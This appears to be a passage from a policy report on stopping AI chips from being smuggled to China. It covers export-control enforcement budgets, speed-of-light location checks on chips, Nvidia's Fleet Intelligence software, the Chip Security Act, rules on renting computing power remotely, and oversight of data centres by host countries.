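Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, gave the latest official budget and staffing figures in written testimony to Congress in July. BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in the 2026 fiscal year, with 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas. The administration has asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 overseas officials in 2027. Kessler described the present staff as having more cases and leads than they can handle.

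BIS has increased its overseas staff from a very small number. Axios (2025) reported that it had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025. Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* describes a time when one officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, the region through which most of the smuggled chips in the court cases passed.

If each of the 25 officials visited one site a week, they would make about 1,250 visits a year. BIS controls far more than AI chips, so those visits would also have to cover machine tools, sensors and aircraft parts. According to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*, the enforcement unit had $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year and generated $192 million in penalties. But penalties come from companies within reach of American courts, which would not include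 a shell company in Kuala Lumpur that has already closed.

### Location from the speed of light

A chip that can prove its identity over the internet can also give evidence of where it is. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of $t$ seconds sets a maximum distance:

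$$d_{\max} = \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

Here $v$ is the signal's speed. Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light travels about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight and the chip takes time to sign.

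If the server is in Singapore, an answer from the chip within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A server in Bangkok would need an answer within roughly 5 milliseconds to rule out China, because the southern tip of Yunnan is only about 800 km away. Using several servers narrows the area further, since each response time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

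A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server that contacted it, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because a congested line or an indirect route can also cause delay. A smuggler can add delay, but this only makes the chip look farther away. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia, the smuggler would have to shorten the delay below what the speed of light allows.

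Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre and other fast links can cut response times, making a chip appear closer than it is if the checker assumes ordinary internet speeds. Radio links can also beat the fibre limit. Only the 1,500 km figure holds for every kind of link, so a cautious checker needs many servers close to the places where chips are supposed to be.

Attackers could also take over one of the servers that measure the delay, or extract a chip's secret key and let an ordinary computer in Malaysia answer in its place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute (2025)* argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are with existing chips.

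### Tests and Nvidia's software

Researchers have built a basic version of the check for the H100. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a separate test that used response times from public measurement points. It ruled out 9 of 11 false locations around the world and accepted the true one. The software discarded a physically impossible result from one of the 169 measurement points, whose recorded coordinates were wrong. The false locations were just places on a map, so the test doesn't show how well the method works against an operator who is trying to cheat.

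Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is free software that data centres install to monitor their chips. It estimates location from the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder. The software was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the US to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery.

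The software monitored over 100,000 chips at the time, fewer than the 136,000 processors that Megaspeed alone had imported. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always from Singapore. Nvidia hasn't said what will happen to customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

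A larger gap is that the software can cryptographically verify only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to NVIDIA. The company says the software can monitor but not verify its Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. Epoch AI assumed that 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s.

Location checks don't work on a chip that is in a box or cut off from the internet. A chip that doesn't report may be in China, in a warehouse or waiting for a repair, and somebody has to find out which. The checks are most useful for deciding where to send the few inspectors available.

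### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, but doesn't prescribe signal delay. Eastland describes the version now in Congress as covering either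 location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a register of serial numbers with regular counts might be enough.

The Senate's defence bill already contained the act in November, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed, agreed to include it in the final version. The act is not yet law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

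### Objections to location checks

Chip companies initially objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. The H100 prototype had already weakened that argument, and Nvidia conceded much of it by making its own tool compulsory.

Customers may fear that if a chip reports its location, Nvidia or the American government can also switch it off. Nvidia says the software has no "kill switch", according to Wccftech. It also says the code that runs on customers' machines can only read data, and it has published that code, so customers can check what it sends. But they can't check what Nvidia does with the data afterwards, and a foreign government might reasonably not want an American company to have a live map of its computers.

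The technical solution to the privacy problem is for the chip to calculate its own location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a device that measures its distance from trusted servers without identifying itself to them, then issues a signed statement that it is in a permitted area. The seller would learn that the chip isn't in China but not which building it is in. This needs better-protected hardware than Nvidia now sells.

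Cost is the weakest objection to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software inside the chips would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At $31,000 a chip, the annual cost equals the price of about 80 to 400 chips.

The risk of lost sales is a stronger objection. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He also said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approval. The check could win back some of the lost sales, but only if BIS treats it as grounds for approving licences faster.

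Nobody has a good way to extend location checks to chips already sold. A manufacturer can send an update to an honest owner's H100s, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. The hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch AI believes had reached China by the end of 2025 would therefore escape the checks until they wore out.

### Renting computers in another country

A customer who rents chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them. The customer sends training data over the internet and receives the finished model the same way. This adds no load to the electricity grid in the customer's country, and satellite images show only a known data centre, for example in Johor, Malaysia. If the chips there report their location, they will correctly report that they are in Malaysia, even though the customer is elsewhere.

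Renting chips also takes much less mining income than buying them. A GPT-4-sized training run needs 10,000 H100s for three months, or about 22 million chip-hours, which would cost $44 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A 100 MW bitcoin farm earned about $47 million a year at November's prices, so one year's gross income could cover the rent. Buying the chips at $23,000 to $31,000 each would take about five to seven years' income. Renting is therefore a much more plausible way to turn mining income into a large model, although there is no public evidence that a sanctioned state has done this, and it would need a provider willing to rent it 10,000 chips.

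### What the new rule allows

The November rule does not restrict renting computing power below its threshold of roughly 750 H100s, although American sanctions and restrictions on help with weapons and military intelligence still apply.

The threshold limits capacity at any one time, with no limit on how long the customer uses it. The total work is

$$\text{operations} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

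At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would perform about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations a year, just under a third of a GPT-4-sized training run. A Chinese company could therefore do a lot of research just under the limit, but it would need more than three years to complete a run of that size.

It might try to rent 700 chips at each of 15 sites. The rule addresses this by adding together "linked" data centres, which share computing resources or workloads. Training one model across 15 sites would probably link them. Separate experiments at unconnected providers would be harder to catch, because no single provider would see the total. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies should share information on customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

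Exporters must now keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and whether restricted owners directly or indirectly control any of them. A data centre's duties continue after delivery. For example, if it bought chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs permission. The rules also cover middlemen, including a customer from an unrestricted country who trains a model for a Chinese customer. A provider therefore can't rely on billing addresses and has to know who its customers work for.

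The exemption for recommendation systems doesn't cover tools that generate new content, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

BIS issued the rule without a specific law on remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would explicitly give the Commerce Department authority to regulate it, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia warned in July that the bill could have a "material impact" on its business, but now wants Congress to provide the legal authority. Without that authority, a company that loses customers would have a better chance of challenging the rule in court.

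### What host countries can require

American officials need permission to inspect a data centre in Johor, but Malaysia can give its own inspectors the right to enter. A host government can make customs clearance, building permits and grid connections conditional on records of chips and customers. It could also require meters that record electricity use often enough to show whether a data hall is training a model.

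Malaysia already required permits for exporting American AI chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. 박 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* that the government was also considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips. Comparing chip imports with electricity use could reveal a company that imports far more chips than it runs.

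Gulf governments could make the same demands. Chips for the United Arab Emirates now generally need an American licence, so the Emirates has a reason to show that it can supervise them. The Emirati company G42 is developing an "assurance framework" to show how customers use its computers. Because this is a company's promise about its own business, a state inspector with access to the billing records would be more convincing.

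Host countries also want the investment, and a strict host could lose customers to a neighbour. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the American rule to reduce demand for AI computing in South-East Asia. But American policy also gives hosts reasons to be strict. BIS considers a country's export controls and cooperation when it decides on licences for the five newly listed countries, and Commerce may restrict imports from places that tolerate evasion.

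### Who operates data centres abroad

The United States could also act through the companies that run data centres. A government has some authority over its own companies wherever they operate, so Washington could order an American cloud company operating in Malaysia to check its customers or cut one off. Such an order would cover chips that are already installed, even when there is no new shipment to license.

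*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this authority might reach, using public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the US. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these were large and made up 48 per cent of total investment. Among projects described as involving AI, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5 per cent of all investment, probably an underestimate because China publishes little.

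Richardson and colleagues combine this with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is on American soil. If American companies run 48 per cent of the rest, Washington could claim authority over

$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 0.76$$

or about three-quarters of the world total. The figure is very rough. It treats investment as a measure of computing capacity, and projects with 36 per cent of the investment had no identified operator. If American companies also ran three-quarters of that unknown part, as they do of the known part, the total would rise to 89 per cent. Missing Chinese data centres would pull it down. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent growth of neoclouds.

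A legal claim to three-quarters of capacity also doesn't guarantee control, because the host country may object and the customer's government may have its own claim. For diversion, who operates the remaining quarter matters more than its size. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have a great deal to lose in the United States and would probably obey an order to check their customers. Megaspeed is a Singapore company, and the buyer in the Supermicro indictment is an unnamed firm in South-East Asia. The US government most needs to reach operators like these, but it can't claim jurisdiction over them based on their nationality.
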